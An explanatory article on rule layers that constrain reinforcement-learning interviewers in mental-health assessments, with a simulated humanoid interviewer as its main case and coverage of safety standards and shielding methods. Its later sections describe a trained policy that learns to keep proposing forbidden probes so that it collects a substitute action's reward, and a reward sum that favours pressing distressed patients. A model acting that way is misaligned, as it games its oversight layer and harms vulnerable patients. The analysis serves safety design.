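# Rule Layers for Reinforcement-Learning Agents in Mental-Health Interviews

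## What a rule layer does in a mental-health interview

A rule layer is a set of fixed, human-written checks on a learning system. Before the system acts, the layer accepts, changes or replaces the proposed action. In a mental-health interview, the learning system is software, sometimes with a robot's body, that asks a person about low mood, sleep or traumatic memories and chooses when to wait, nod or ask for more. Developers can train such an interviewer by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score for what follows and gradually shifts towards the actions that score well. The method suits conversation because nobody can write down in advance the right pause after every possible answer. But it doesn't guarantee how the interviewer will respond to answers that never came up in training, and a person in such an interview may well give one.

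The main case here is a humanoid interviewer that Cenacchi, Richards and Cao (2025) trained in simulation at Macquarie University in Sydney and describe in *Learning When to Ask*. It is meant to run eventually on a socially assistive robot, which helps people through social rather than physical interaction. *Social Robot Interventions in Mental Health Care and Their Outcomes* (Guemghar, Pires de Oliveira Padilha and colleagues, 2022) uses roughly this definition. *Use of Social Robots in Mental Health and Well-Being Research* (Scoglio, Reilly and colleagues, 2019) also requires a physical body, which excludes figures on a screen and therefore, for now, the Macquarie interviewer.

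Research on these robots offers little direct guidance for interviewing. Of the 30 studies that Guemghar and colleagues reviewed, 24 involved people with dementia and only one involved people with depression; 18 used animal-shaped robots, most often a seal. The nearest precedents are two small studies reviewed by Scoglio and colleagues. Robots held counselling-style conversations about exercise with 20 psychology students in the first, and about stress with 12 male students in the second. The second study compared a robot that nodded with one that did not, and the students rated the dialogue with the nodding robot favourably. Such a nod is a backchannel, a short sign of listening. Guemghar and colleagues also reported that some robots interrupted people, spoke too fast or left long pauses. In psychiatric consultation by language model, *MIND* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement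 learning for questioning and diagnosis together.

### One turn in the terms of reinforcement learning

Suppose the interviewer asks how often the person feels down, depressed or hopeless. After a long silence, the person says "most days" and looks away.

The state is the information the agent has at a given moment, which might include the person's answer, the length of the silence, the direction of the person's gaze and the number of questions left. The action is what the agent does next, such as waiting two more seconds, nodding, moving to the next question or asking a follow-up. The reward is a number that the developers' formula then assigns to the result. It could be higher, for example, if the agent learned something useful without talking over the person. The policy is the learned function that maps what the agent observes to the action it proposes. Training adjusts the policy over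 thousands of practice interviews to increase the rewards.

The agent does not maximise the reward of each turn separately. It maximises the return, the sum of rewards over the whole interview, with later rewards counting for slightly less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the present turn, r₁ for the next, and γ is a discount factor just below 1. Cenacchi and colleagues set γ at 0.985 in interviews of 25 turns, so a reward on the last turn still counts for 0.985²⁴, about 70%, of the same reward on the first. A policy trained this way can choose an action that earns less now but improves the interview later, such as a long wait that uses up time but brings a fuller answer. It can also choose a follow-up question that hurts the person, if making the final score more certain adds more to the return than the hurt takes away.

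### The Macquarie interviewer

The project's robot is Ameca, a humanoid with a motorised face and neck. Practising on the real machine is slow. Cenacchi and colleagues list wear on the neck and eye motors, sensor recalibration, technicians' time and room bookings, and clinics can offer only a limited number of participants. They therefore trained a digital copy of Ameca with 276 virtual patients. Each patient is a realistic animated figure whose speech, facial movements, gaze and posture are based on the Extended Distress Analysis Interview Corpus, a collection of recorded interviews with clinical labels. The team modelled the behaviour in the recordings but did not copy faces or voices. All the results come from simulation, and no human patient has talked to the trained interviewer.

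Two standard questionnaires give the interview its structure. The PHQ-8 has eight questions on depression, covering interest, mood, sleep, energy, appetite, self-worth, concentration and restlessness or slowness. Each answer scores from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), and a total of 10 or more out of 24 indicates probable major depression. The PCL-C has 17 questions on the effects of past stressful experiences, each scored from 1 to 5. It can be read by total, with a cut-off usually between 44 and 50 out of 85, or by pattern, which requires at least one symptom of reliving the event, three of avoidance or numbness and two of being constantly on edge.

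The agent must ask these 25 questions, called mandatory items, word for word. Any other question it asks is a probe. The patient replies in ordinary language, and a small language model converts the reply into a score. High uncertainty about a score or high severity can trigger a probe, so the system tends to ask more questions of the people who report the most suffering.

None of the 25 items is about suicide or self-harm. The closest is a PCL-C question about feeling that one's future will be cut short. If a patient has thoughts of suicide or self-harm, they will come up unprompted in an answer about something else, and that answer's score, between 0 and 3, can't record them.

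The team compared three learning methods and favoured TD3 (Twin Delayed Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient). TD3 trains one neural network, the actor, to output an action and two others, the critics, to estimate the return that will follow. It learns from the lower of the two estimates to avoid overestimating the return. It also updates the actor less often than the critics and adds a little noise to the actions when it computes its targets, which keeps the actor from fitting errors in the estimates.

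Cenacchi and colleagues give two descriptions of what the policy can observe and do not reconcile them. Their overview describes a network that combines speech, face, gaze and posture. In the section with the formulas, the state is a list of 20 numbers, made up of ten features of how the conversation is going and ten weights for how much a clinician cares about each measure of quality. The critics in that section take 25 inputs, which are those 20 numbers and the five that make up an action. If the formulas are accurate, a patient's words reach the policy only through summary measures such as pace and coverage (the share of required items completed), so the policy could not respond to a disclosure even in principle.

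It is also safest to treat the paper as a preprint for now. The manuscript uses the proceedings template of AAMAS 2026, a conference on autonomous agents, and lists the editors as "Anonymous", but the template is not evidence of acceptance. Cenacchi and colleagues posted the manuscript on 28 November 2025, before the 22 December date for notifying authors listed in IFAAMAS's *25th International Conference on Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems* (2026). The programme committee accepted 338 full papers and 193 extended abstracts, according to IFAAMAS's *Welcome Message from the Chairs* (2026), but whether this paper is one of them is unconfirmed. IFAAMAS says in its *Submission Instructions* that it will openly publish every accepted paper, with its reviews on the OpenReview site, so readers can check.

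### Why a good average can hide a harmful action

Cenacchi and colleagues give two formulas for the reward. One adds up gains in diagnostic accuracy, sensitivity to depression and post-traumatic stress, and rapport, which they calculate from response timing and interruptions. The other multiplies each of ten measures of the conversation by its weight and adds the products:

r = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + w₁₀m₁₀

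Neither formula has an explicit term for the patient's distress. The authors name only some of the ten measures, and those concern completeness, timing, spread of topics and errors. One of the unnamed measures might capture distress.

Even a distress term would not settle the matter, because in a sum a large enough gain on one measure can offset any loss on another. Suppose, with invented figures, that a pressing style of follow-up adds 0.02 to the reward in ordinary interviews but does serious harm in one interview in a thousand. Pressing raises the average reward unless the penalty for harm exceeds 999 × 0.02, or about 20. In the Macquarie runs, the TD3 policy's reward rose by only 0.024 over the whole of training, to 0.643. A penalty of 5 or 10 would look severe on that scale, but a developer who chose it would still get a policy that presses.

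Making the penalty even larger helps only if the harmful case turns up in training and the simulator recognises it as harmful. If one person in a thousand has a trait, the chance that 276 people picked at random include nobody with it is 0.999²⁷⁶, or about 76%. Running more practice interviews with the same 276 patients does not change this. Distress may be far more common than that in a real clinic, but it covers many particular reactions, each of which can be rare.

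The Macquarie team widens the range of its simulated patients' behaviour through what it calls counterfactual replay. The simulator copies a moment in the interview with a slightly lower brow, a little more gaze aversion or a change in the voice, and training penalises the policy if its action differs between the original and the copy. This is meant to keep the policy's timing steady when the variation is harmless, which is sensible for most turns. It adds no new disclosures, though, because it changes how patients look and sound but not what they say. It may also cause a problem, because the policy learns to carry on as before even when a slight turning away is the first sign that a question has hurt.

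Unlike a term in the reward, a rule cannot be outweighed by other goals. The rule "Do not probe after a statement of this kind" applies no matter how much probing would add to coverage, and it applies equally in the first such interview and in every later one. But a rule covers only situations that its writers foresaw and that the system can detect.

### The rules as stated

Cenacchi and colleagues describe their rule layer in a single sentence, which names three groups of checks on proposed probes.

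The first group consists of whitelists and de-escalation templates. A whitelist lists the questions or actions the agent may use, and the layer blocks anything else. A de-escalation template is a pre-approved response that replaces a probe when the person is distressed or at risk.

The rule layer also sets a dwell cap for each topic, which limits the time or number of turns the interview may spend on it. The cap prevents an agent that is still uncertain about a score from repeatedly returning to a painful memory to settle it.

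The third group is "timeouts/fallbacks that favor well-being and oversight". A timeout is a time limit after which the system stops waiting and takes a set action. A fallback is a simple, predetermined behaviour that takes over when the policy, a sensor or a rule check becomes unreliable, such as when background noise makes speech recognition useless.

An override occurs when the rule layer changes or replaces a proposed action. The paper says the system logs every override "with the relevant reward terms" to create an auditable record, in line with guidance on socially assistive robots and AI ethics.

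The paper contains no rule text, thresholds or sample log, so a reader cannot tell how long a dwell cap lasts, what counts as distress, what order the checks run in or who receives an alert. Dwell limits also appear in the turn manager, the component that controls pauses, waiting, backchannels and interruptions. The paper does not specify which limit applies if the two conflict.

A more basic problem is that the rules check probes, but the policy outputs only five numbers, which set timing and backchannels. Some other component must choose and word the probes, and the paper does not describe it. An interview also lasts 25 turns, and the mandatory items (8 plus 17) use all of them. Either the probes happen within those turns, or the training runs contained very few probes and the rule layer had little to check.

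The list of future work supports the same conclusion, since it includes content-safety filters for sensitive disclosures and formal procedures for reporting incidents. The team's paper *To be or not to be* (Richards and Cenacchi, 2026) counts sensitive disclosures among the ethical concerns about agents of this type. But if the filters are not yet built, the existing rules probably do not react to what a patient says, and a de-escalation template needs something to trigger it.

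### An invented turn from answer to log entry

The following turn is made up, and it supplies the details that the paper leaves out.

The interviewer asks the sixth PHQ-8 item, about feeling that you are a failure or have let your family down. The patient answers, "Nearly every day. They'd be better off without me." The language model scores the answer 3, the maximum. High severity calls for a follow-up, so the system proposes asking, "In what way do you feel you have let them down?"

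The rule layer now runs its checks before the robot speaks. The question passes the first check because it is on the whitelist of follow-ups that clinicians approved as reasonable for this item. It passes the second because it would be the first probe on self-worth, and the dwell cap allows two. The last check compares the patient's words with a list of statements that may indicate suicidal thinking. "Better off without me" is on the list, so the layer blocks the probe.

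The robot instead uses a de-escalation template: "Thank you for telling me that. I'm going to stop the questions here and ask a colleague to join us." At the same time, the system alerts the clinician on duty, which begins the hand-over (the transfer of the conversation to a responsible human).

The whitelist alone would have allowed the harmful question. The question's wording was harmless, and it would have been a good question after a milder answer to the same item. A rule that checks only the proposed sentence gives the same result in both situations, so the layer needs its own access to the patient's answer, especially if the policy receives only summary measures.

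The log entry records the time, the turn, the patient's answer and its score, the blocked probe, the rule that blocked it, the template that replaced it, the alert and the reward terms. The interview ended with 6 of 25 mandatory items complete (24% coverage) and with uncertainty about post-traumatic stress as high as at the start. By the reward formula the interview failed, although the robot did the right thing. The reward terms therefore help an auditor see why the system selected the probe, but they are not a grade of the robot's conduct.

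Even for that purpose, the promise to log "the relevant reward terms" is ambiguous. The simulator calculates a reward after an action has taken place, and the blocked probe never did. The critics can estimate what an action would have earned, but each produces a single total that doesn't separate coverage from rapport. Their estimates are also based on the five timing numbers, not the wording of a question. A log could therefore contain either the template's actual reward terms or a rough total for the blocked probe's timing, and an auditor would need to know which one it contains.

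## What guidance on socially assistive robots says about safety risks

A rule layer blocks only the harms its writers anticipated, so they need a list of possible harms before writing the rules. Published guidance on robots is an obvious source for that list, but most of it covers machines that can hit, trap or drop someone. The risks from an interviewer come instead from the questions it asks, the answers it misunderstands and the records it keeps.

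Early work on socially assistive robots treated the lack of physical contact as a safety advantage. Matarić, Eriksson and colleagues (2007), in *Socially assistive robotics for post-stroke rehabilitation*, wrote that with social rather than physical interaction "the majority of the safety concern is alleviated". This was reasonable in their setting. Many rehabilitation machines held a stroke patient's arm and moved it with motors, which could wrench it. Their robot never touched the patient. It was a wheeled base with a camera, a laser scanner and a loudspeaker, and it watched patients shelve magazines and encouraged them to continue.

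The Macquarie interviewer would not touch anyone either, and that removes almost none of its risks. The stroke study already contains hints of several.

One safety risk is distress. Matarić and colleagues compared a robot that prompted the patient once with one that kept prompting, expecting persistence to improve compliance. Patients exercised much more with the robot than without it, and they preferred the livelier versions. Persistent prompting is fairly harmless when the subject is magazines, but it is a hazard when the subject is an assault.

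Another risk is wrong assessment. The robot judged the exercise by the movement of the arm, and one patient discovered that lifting an empty hand would fool it, and enjoyed doing so. The researchers worked around the problem by counting the magazines on the shelf. An automated interviewer also relies on outward signs, but it has no physical result to check them against. If its language model classifies "I manage" as "not at all", the error can't be detected from the score alone.

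Matarić and colleagues also warned that authority and attachment would matter once a robot spent hours a day with a patient for months. A single interview leaves little time for attachment to grow into dependence, but the system's authority can mislead people from the first minute. A patient may wrongly assume that a clinician is listening live and will act on what they say, and a clinician may mistake 25 completed scores for a sound assessment.

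The Macquarie design adds two hazards of its own. According to Cenacchi and colleagues, the turn manager inserts nods and other backchannels when the policy's entropy is high, that is, when the policy is least certain what to do. A person will probably read a nod as a sign of having been understood, when it can instead reflect that uncertainty. This is a form of deception even if nobody intended it.

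The other risk is loss of privacy. The system stores speech, text, facial movements, gaze, posture and timing for later training. This exposes nobody when the patients are animated, but with real patients it creates a detailed recording of people describing the worst things that have happened to them. Cenacchi and colleagues cite people's readiness to disclose to a machine as an argument for such interviewers, but that readiness also makes the recordings more sensitive.

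### What the standards cover

Safety standards distinguish a hazard, which is a potential source of harm, from the harm itself. Risk combines how severe the harm would be with how likely it is. The main standard for personal care robots, ISO 13482 (*Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots*, 2014), requires manufacturers and suppliers to identify hazards, estimate the risks and reduce them to an acceptable level. It names three types of robot in particular, mobile servants, physical assistants and person carriers, none of which describes a robot that sits opposite someone and asks questions.

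The hazards in the 2014 edition are mostly physical, such as batteries, sharp shapes, noise, collisions and instability. Two headings are more relevant to interviewing. One covers stress, posture and usage, and the other covers incorrect autonomous decisions and actions. *Robots at your service*, a consumer guide from the British standards body BSI, illustrates the second with a robot that carries people, which should check that its passenger is properly seated before moving. An interviewer could likewise check that the person is ready before it raises the subject of trauma. This would extend the standard to a new use, though, because nothing in the guide suggests that its drafters were considering conversation.

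ISO 13482 excludes robots that are medical devices. A robot that scores people for depression and post-traumatic stress may well count as one, depending on local law and the maker's stated purpose. If so, the standard does not apply, although its safety principles can still be useful for excluded robots, according to ISO. BSI's guide adds that the standard does not cover ethical issues.

Anyone citing the standard should first check which edition is current. ISO's catalogue lists the 2014 text as current but due for revision. In June 2026 it still showed the replacement, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, as a final draft awaiting formal approval. *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, a page from the testing company Intertek, already advertises a webinar on an "updated EN ISO 13482:2026 standard". This conflicts with ISO's listing, but a company's webinar page is weak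 evidence that a standard has been published.

The new edition would help the designers of an interviewer a little more. ISO's *Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), the version that national bodies voted on, includes stationary robots, gives mental stress its own heading and adds a clause on cyber security and data privacy. However, it has only about one page on mental stress, compared with eight on robot motion, and it still excludes medical devices.

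BSI's *BS 8611:2023* (2023) fits the interviewer much better because it defines ethical hazards to include psychological and social hazards, not only physical ones. Distress, deception and dependence all count under that definition. The standard is for designers, managers, operators and system integrators, so it applies to the clinic that runs the robot as well as the company that builds it. As a guide, it recommends measures but does not require them.

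On 27 March 2023, BSI replaced its *Guide to the ethical design and application of robots and robotic systems* (2016) with the current edition. BSI says the revision updated the first table and two clauses to help users identify ethical risks. The clause headings of the 2016 edition show the order of work: ethical risk assessment, guidelines and measures, system design, verification and validation, then information for use. Writing rules belongs after the risk assessment and before verification and validation.

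Ethical risk assessment is a method rather than a standard, so no one is formally required to use it. *Ethical Risk Assessment for Social Robots* (2022) describes it as ordinary risk assessment extended to cover ethical risks as well as safety risks. Its two worked examples are a hypothetical robot teddy bear called RoboTed and a real toy called Purrble. Because the method starts with what could go wrong for a particular user, it also applies to clinical interviews, even though they are very different from toys.

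### From hazards to rules

The 2024 draft of ISO 13482 repeats three headings under many of its hazards: inherently safe design, safeguarding and information for use. Safety engineers normally work through them in that order, first trying to remove the hazard, then guarding against what is left, and finally warning people about any remaining risk. A rule layer belongs to the second step, so before writing a rule about follow-up questions on trauma, a team should ask whether the robot needs to ask any. Leaving those questions to a clinician would be inherently safer than any limit on how many the robot asks.

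For each hazard that remains after that question, the table lists a suggested rule and something the rule cannot address. The entries are examples and do not come from the standards.

| Hazard | A rule the layer could apply | What the rule cannot reach |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | Block further probes on a topic after a set number, or after a sign of distress | Hurt from the mandatory items themselves |
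| Deception | Block sentences that claim feeling or understanding; suppress nods when speech recognition fails | The impression that a human-like face makes |
| Dependence | Refuse sessions beyond the number agreed with the clinic | Loneliness between sessions |
| Loss of privacy | Block probes that ask for names or addresses; stop recording on request | Who opens the recordings later |
| Misplaced trust | Say at the start that this is a machine, and who will read the answers and when | A clinician who accepts the score without reading the answers |
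| Wrong assessment | Send unclear or contradictory answers to a clinician unscored | An answer that is clear, plausible and false |

Most of these rules would not fit the Macquarie layer as described, because it checks only proposed probes. A rule about nods has to act on the turn manager, and a rule about recording has to act on storage. Starting from the hazards shows a team how much of the system the layer needs to control, while starting from the existing checks and looking for matching hazards will turn up little besides distress.

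### Repeated questions about trauma

Repeated questioning about trauma is a useful example of a hazard because the questionnaire and the training objective cause it together. The first eight items of the PCL-C all refer to a stressful past experience. They ask about memories of it, dreams about it, reliving it, being upset by reminders, physical reactions to reminders, avoiding thinking or talking about it, avoiding situations that recall it, and trouble remembering parts of it. A person therefore hears eight reminders in a row before any probe.

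Someone who finds the subject unbearable is likely to answer briefly or vaguely, and training rewards the system for clearing up the uncertainty this leaves. The sixth item is the worst case because answering "extremely" means the person avoids talking about the event, yet that high score can trigger a request to talk about it.

The questionnaire's fourth and fifth items cover becoming very upset and having a pounding heart, trouble breathing or sweating when something recalls the event. The interview also recalls the event, so it can bring on these symptoms in people who have them. They might also break off the interview or stay away from the clinic afterwards.

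To decide how dependable a safety function must be, the 2024 draft of ISO 13482 considers severity, probability and the possibility of avoiding the harm. Here is one way to rate this hazard:

- **Severity:** serious, because the distress could outlast the interview and put someone off treatment.
- **Probability:** unknown. Cenacchi and colleagues have no data on it and could not have any, since a simulated patient cannot be hurt. Clinicians would have to estimate it and then revise the estimate in supervised pilots.
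- **Avoidance:** poor. A person can step back from a moving robot, and in principle can also decline a question. Someone who is distressed, or who thinks that the robot speaks for the clinic, may not feel able to.

These ratings are judgements, but they are enough to justify a strict rule. The rule could treat the first eight PCL-C items as one topic and allow at most two probes on it, with no further probes if the person scores 4 or 5 out of 5 on upset, physical reactions or avoidance of the subject.

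The first sentence matters because the number of questions depends on what counts as a topic. If the designers count each of the eight items as a separate topic with two probes, the person can face 8 + 16 = 24 questions about one event, compared with a maximum of 8 + 2 = 10 if the event is the topic. The rule in the last sentence is practical because it uses scores that the system already holds, so it works without a camera or a model that recognises distress.

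The rule loses a little diagnostic detail. When a clinician reads the PCL-C by pattern, only one symptom of reliving the event is required, and a high score for upset or physical reactions meets that requirement. More questions about reliving could not change that part of the result, but they could move the total by a few points, which matters for someone near the cut-off. A clinician can ask those questions later, in person.

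A good deal of risk remains. The memory, dream and reliving items come before the items that trigger the ban, so the agent may already have used both probes before the ban takes effect. Forbidding probes on those three items would prevent this. The language model can also misread an answer and leave the score too low to trigger the ban. Even a harmless-looking probe about sleep can bring up nightmares about the event. The rule doesn't affect the eight mandatory items, so the team needs other measures for those, such as telling the person beforehand that they may skip any question and having someone on duty who can stop the interview.

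### The Macquarie paper's claim of alignment

Cenacchi and colleagues describe the record their layer produces as "aligned with socially assistive robotics and AI ethics guidance", but readers can't check this claim using either of the two works they cite for it.

*The Ethics of Algorithms: Mapping the Debate* (Mittelstadt and others, 2016), the AI ethics reference, surveys ethical concerns about algorithms in general. It can support the broad case for keeping a record of automated decisions, but it does not set requirements for a robot that interviews patients.

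The paper's robotics reference is "Safety and Risk in Socially Assistive Robotics", which it attributes to Kohei Nakamura and others and places in volume 5 of the *Annual Review of Control, Robotics, and Autonomous Systems*. The computer-science bibliography dblp lists 27 articles in that volume (2022), and none has that title or an author called Nakamura. Their page numbers run from 1 to 716 with no gap large enough for another article. A web search for the title did not find it either.

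Cenacchi and colleagues rely heavily on the reference, citing it five times, including for the safety target of clinical agents and for their plans on incident reporting. In three of those places, the only other source they cite is a survey of methods for analysing human behaviour from several kinds of signal. They cite neither ISO 13482 nor BS 8611.

The rules can still be good, since a dwell cap protects a patient equally well whatever the paper cites. But a reader can't tell from the word "aligned" which hazards the team considered, or whether anyone assessed them. Compliance with a published standard is a firmer claim. According to BSI's guide, following ISO 13482 is voluntary in Britain, but an organisation that falsely claims to comply can be reported to Trading Standards, the consumer-protection authority. A table matching each rule to a hazard in a named edition of a standard would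 let a reader check the Macquarie claim in minutes.

### Autonomy and supervision

How much supervision an interviewer needs depends partly on how much socially assistive robots already do alone. *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics*, a systematic review from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, describes a move towards more autonomous robots. Earlier studies relied on the Wizard-of-Oz method, in which a hidden person operates the robot while the participant believes it acts by itself.

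That history affects how to read older results. A hidden operator who sees a participant start to cry can change the subject, so a study may have had no incidents because the operator prevented them. Without an operator, the rule layer has to prevent them using much less information.

Most current uses of humanoid robots are specialised and often need a person to control the robot remotely, according to an International Federation of Robotics release carried in LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). The federation counted about 7,000 full-size humanoids sold worldwide in 2025. That figure covers commercial machines of every kind, so it shows little about conversation in clinics.

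New standards for humanoids will not fill the gap soon. ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다* (2026) reports that ISO plans to publish ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial robots that fall over when they lose power, around May 2028. Hazard analysis for care robots is also unsettled. *Assuring Safety for Assistive Robots in Health and Social Care*, a call for papers in a Frontiers journal, invites research on how a user's changing condition affects safety and how broad hazard analyses should be. This suggests that an interviewer's hazard list drawn up for people with mild symptoms may not suit the same people in a crisis.

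Developers of these robots give cautious advice on supervision. Matarić and colleagues meant their robot to supplement therapists' work, not replace it, and it reported each patient's progress to the rehabilitation staff. Cenacchi and colleagues propose Wizard-of-Oz trials and pilots with a clinician in the loop before any wider use. They do not specify whether the clinician would approve each probe beforehand or only watch and step in.

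For the first pilots, it is better to have the clinician approve each probe beforehand, because a question can't be withdrawn once it has been asked. This slows the conversation, which is awkward for a system trained to get its timing right. It also helps the team test the hazard list, because when the clinician refuses a probe that the rules allowed, the team can ask which hazard the clinician saw and add it if it is missing.

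## How a rule layer overrides a learned policy

After writing its rules, a team has to decide how they will override the policy. A rule can act before the policy chooses an action, or after the choice it can replace the action, adjust it or send it back to the policy. This decision affects what the person in the interview hears and, if the policy is still in training, what the policy learns.

### The set of admissible actions

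Research on safe reinforcement learning begins with the set of admissible actions, meaning those the system may take in its present state. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define it with a checking function φ. The function takes a state s and an action a, and returns 1 if a check proves the action safe and 0 if not:

A(s) = {a : φ(s, a) = 1}

The set changes with the state, so the same follow-up can be admissible after one answer and inadmissible after another.

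Krasowski and colleagues allow the safety check φ to reject a safe action but never to pass an unsafe one. A drone's checker can meet this standard because physics limits where the drone can be a moment later. No phrase list or language model can meet it for conversation, so a rule layer for interviews has to use an approximate set of safe actions and will sometimes pass a question it should have blocked.

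An action can also be inadmissible because of its later consequences. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a 100-litre hot-water tank that must never overflow. Up to 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Opening the valve at 95 litres breaks no rule immediately, but 6 more litres might flow in before the valve is allowed to close. The shield, the component that enforces the rules, therefore keeps the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

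A rule layer may have to refuse a question because too few turns remain for the required follow-up. Suppose a clinic requires two calming turns after any probe about trauma, and the interview has 25 turns. A probe on turn 24 leaves room for only one calming turn, so the layer has to refuse it, however mild the wording.

### Four ways to enforce the set

Suppose that after a painful answer, the policy would ask a follow-up with probability 0.5, go to the next mandatory item with probability 0.3 and wait with probability 0.2. The rules forbid the follow-up.

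Masking removes forbidden actions before the policy chooses. Suppose the policy gives a follow-up question a probability of 0.5, the next item 0.3 and waiting 0.2. If a rule forbids the follow-up, the layer divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so the next item gets 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6 and waiting gets 0.4. This keeps the policy's relative preferences, but the layer must work out every permitted action on every turn. That is easy for a whitelist of 60 questions, which needs 60 checks, but impractical for a language model that can write any sentence.

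In replacement, the policy chooses an action, and the rule layer swaps it for another if it fails the check. The substitute can be a random permitted action or a fixed one. Alshiekh and colleagues also let the policy output a ranked list of actions, from which the shield takes the highest-ranked permitted one. Replacement is practical because it works on a policy that has already been trained, and the policy needs no information about the shield.

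Projection replaces the policy's proposed action with the nearest permitted one. If a rule caps a pause at 9 seconds and the policy proposes 12, the result is 9. Projection requires a measure of distance between actions, and there is no obvious distance between waiting and asking about sleep. A team could compare sentences by meaning, but the permitted question closest in meaning to a harmful one may be nearly as harmful.

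The layer can also make the policy generate a new proposal. With unlimited independent attempts, the result is the same as masking. But a person is waiting for a reply, so a real system has to limit the attempts and have a fallback if they run out.

| Method | Next item | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Replacement with a random permitted action | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Replacement with a fixed action (waiting) | 0.30 | 0.70 |
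| New proposals until one passes | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Projection | undefined | undefined |

Krasowski and colleagues compared masking, replacement and projection on two simulated balancing tasks, a pendulum and a drone that moves in a vertical plane. They used five learning algorithms, including TD3, with ten random starts each. Without protection, the policies still broke the safety limits after training had levelled off, but with any of the three methods they never did. Replacement earned the highest reward on average and relied least on the safety mechanism. Projection was awkward in practice because small numerical errors could leave the calculation without a solution.

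These results favour replacement, but the version in the main comparison picked a permitted action at random. A random permitted thrust does a drone little harm, but an interviewer choosing among permitted sentences at random could ask about appetite straight after a disclosure, so it needs a fixed substitute. Krasowski and colleagues found that a fixed fail-safe action, combined with a penalty for needing it, was also among the best performers.

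A literature survey found 47 papers on methods with hard guarantees, for drones, cars, power grids and similar systems. None of them deals with conversation, so choosing a method for an interviewing agent is a matter of judgement. A sensible division would be masking for questions on a fixed list, projection for numbers such as pause lengths, and replacing the agent's action with a fixed one after any sign of risk.

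### What a guarantee depends on

The proof that a shielded system stays safe works one step at a time. The system starts in a safe state, and each permitted action leads only to safe states that have at least one permitted action. The system therefore stays safe to the end.

A rule layer can't assume that an interview starts in a safe state, because the person may already be in crisis. The layer must always leave the agent a permitted action, and handing over to a clinician can serve as that action only if one is on duty. It must also check every action before the agent takes it, but the Macquarie layer checks only probes.

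The hardest requirements to meet are that the system observes the state correctly within known error limits and that its model covers everything the environment might do. Krasowski and colleagues state that provably safe methods do not apply where no such model exists. Nobody has such a model of a distressed person. Alshiekh and colleagues count behaviour outside the model as a win for the shield, because their proof covers only environments that fit the model. That is fair in a proof, but it means the result does not guarantee safety for patients.

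A team can still guarantee something narrower by writing the rule about the robot's own behaviour. Alshiekh and colleagues write their rules in temporal logic, where G means "at every moment from now on". A rule for an interviewer could be:

G(flag → G ¬probe)

The rule is that once the system raises a risk flag, it never probes again in that interview. If every utterance passes through the layer, whether the robot follows this rule depends only on the software. The guarantee does not cover whether the system raises the flag when it should, or how the person feels.

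Rules can also be too strict. Krasowski and colleagues give the example of a car that stays safe by standing at the roadside forever. Similarly, an interviewer that handed over at every sad word would follow the rules but rarely finish an interview.

Alshiekh and colleagues compute their shield in advance from a fixed set of rules, which is inconvenient if a clinician wants a lower dwell cap for one patient. Later research, including *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025), covers rules with adjustable parameters.

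### The five values that the Macquarie policy controls

Each of the five numbers that the Macquarie policy outputs has a fixed range.

| Value | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Target response latency | 10 | 24 |
| Maximum wait before intervening | 3 | 9 |
| Backchannel rate | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Interruption tolerance or threshold | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| Gain on small signs of attention | 0.85 | 1.15 |

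Cenacchi and colleagues give no units. The first two rows are unlikely to both be in seconds, because the shortest target latency (10) would then be longer than the longest wait before intervening (9). The fourth row is also ambiguous, because a higher tolerance and a higher threshold could have opposite effects on how often the robot interrupts.

The policy cannot leave these ranges. Its last layer squashes each raw output z into a number σ(z) between 0 and 1, then stretches that number over the range from the lower bound ℓ to the upper bound h:

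a = ℓ + (h − ℓ) × σ(z)

An output of z = 0 gives σ(z) = 0.5, so each value is the midpoint of its range: 17, 6, 0.625, 0.35 and 1.00. This rescaling is masking applied to numbers, because forbidden values are never available. Krasowski and colleagues propose a similar rescaling, but their range changes with the state.

In the Macquarie system the range is the same in every state, and the lower bounds restrict the policy as much as the upper ones. With a backchannel rate of at least 0.40, the policy can't stop the nods and murmurs, even when speech recognition has failed. The limit of 9 on waiting also applies when someone is crying and needs longer. A rule for such moments has to bypass the policy and set the values directly.

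A rule layer might be able to switch to fixed timing with little loss on the measures used in the simulated interview. The Macquarie team also tested the cross-entropy method, which searches for one good setting of the five values and keeps it whatever the patient does. Its final reward was 0.649, compared with 0.643 for TD3, and its rapport score was 0.711, compared with 0.635. TD3 scored higher on pace, with 0.779 against 0.738.

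Limiting the five values to set ranges doesn't check the content of a question. All five can be in the middle of their ranges while the robot asks for details of an assault. A limit of 9 permits a pause of 8 because 8 is less than 9, but questions have no such order, so a range can't determine which ones are acceptable.

Cenacchi and colleagues write that the policy proposes the probes, but none of the five values selects a probe, so the rule layer may not be overriding the policy. If a separate script picks the probes and the policy only times them, retraining the policy would barely reduce the number of blocked questions.

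Alternatively, the policy may have another output that the formulas omit. The paper also does not specify whether the layer removes forbidden questions before the policy chooses or replaces them afterwards, although the word "override" suggests replacement. If a log shows 40 blocked questions about an assault, a team repairing the system needs these details to know which component to change.

### Learning from overridden actions

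TD3 learns from a replay buffer, which stores the state, action, reward and next state for each past turn. After an override, the stored action could be either the one the policy proposed or the one the robot carried out. Cenacchi and colleagues do not specify which one their buffer stores.

In an invented example, a person gives a painful answer, and the policy can propose either a forbidden probe or the next mandatory item. The mandatory item earns a reward of 0.60. If the policy proposes the probe, the rule layer replaces it with a short calming template that only the layer can use. The template earns 0.70 because the person then answers more fully. For simplicity, later rewards don't count. The policy initially values both options at 0.50, and after each attempt it moves its estimate for the option it proposed halfway towards the reward.

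If the buffer records the template's reward under the probe, the probe's estimate rises from 0.50 to 0.60, 0.65 and then 0.675, approaching 0.70, while the estimate for the next item approaches only 0.60. The policy therefore learns to propose the forbidden probe every time, even though no patient has heard it.

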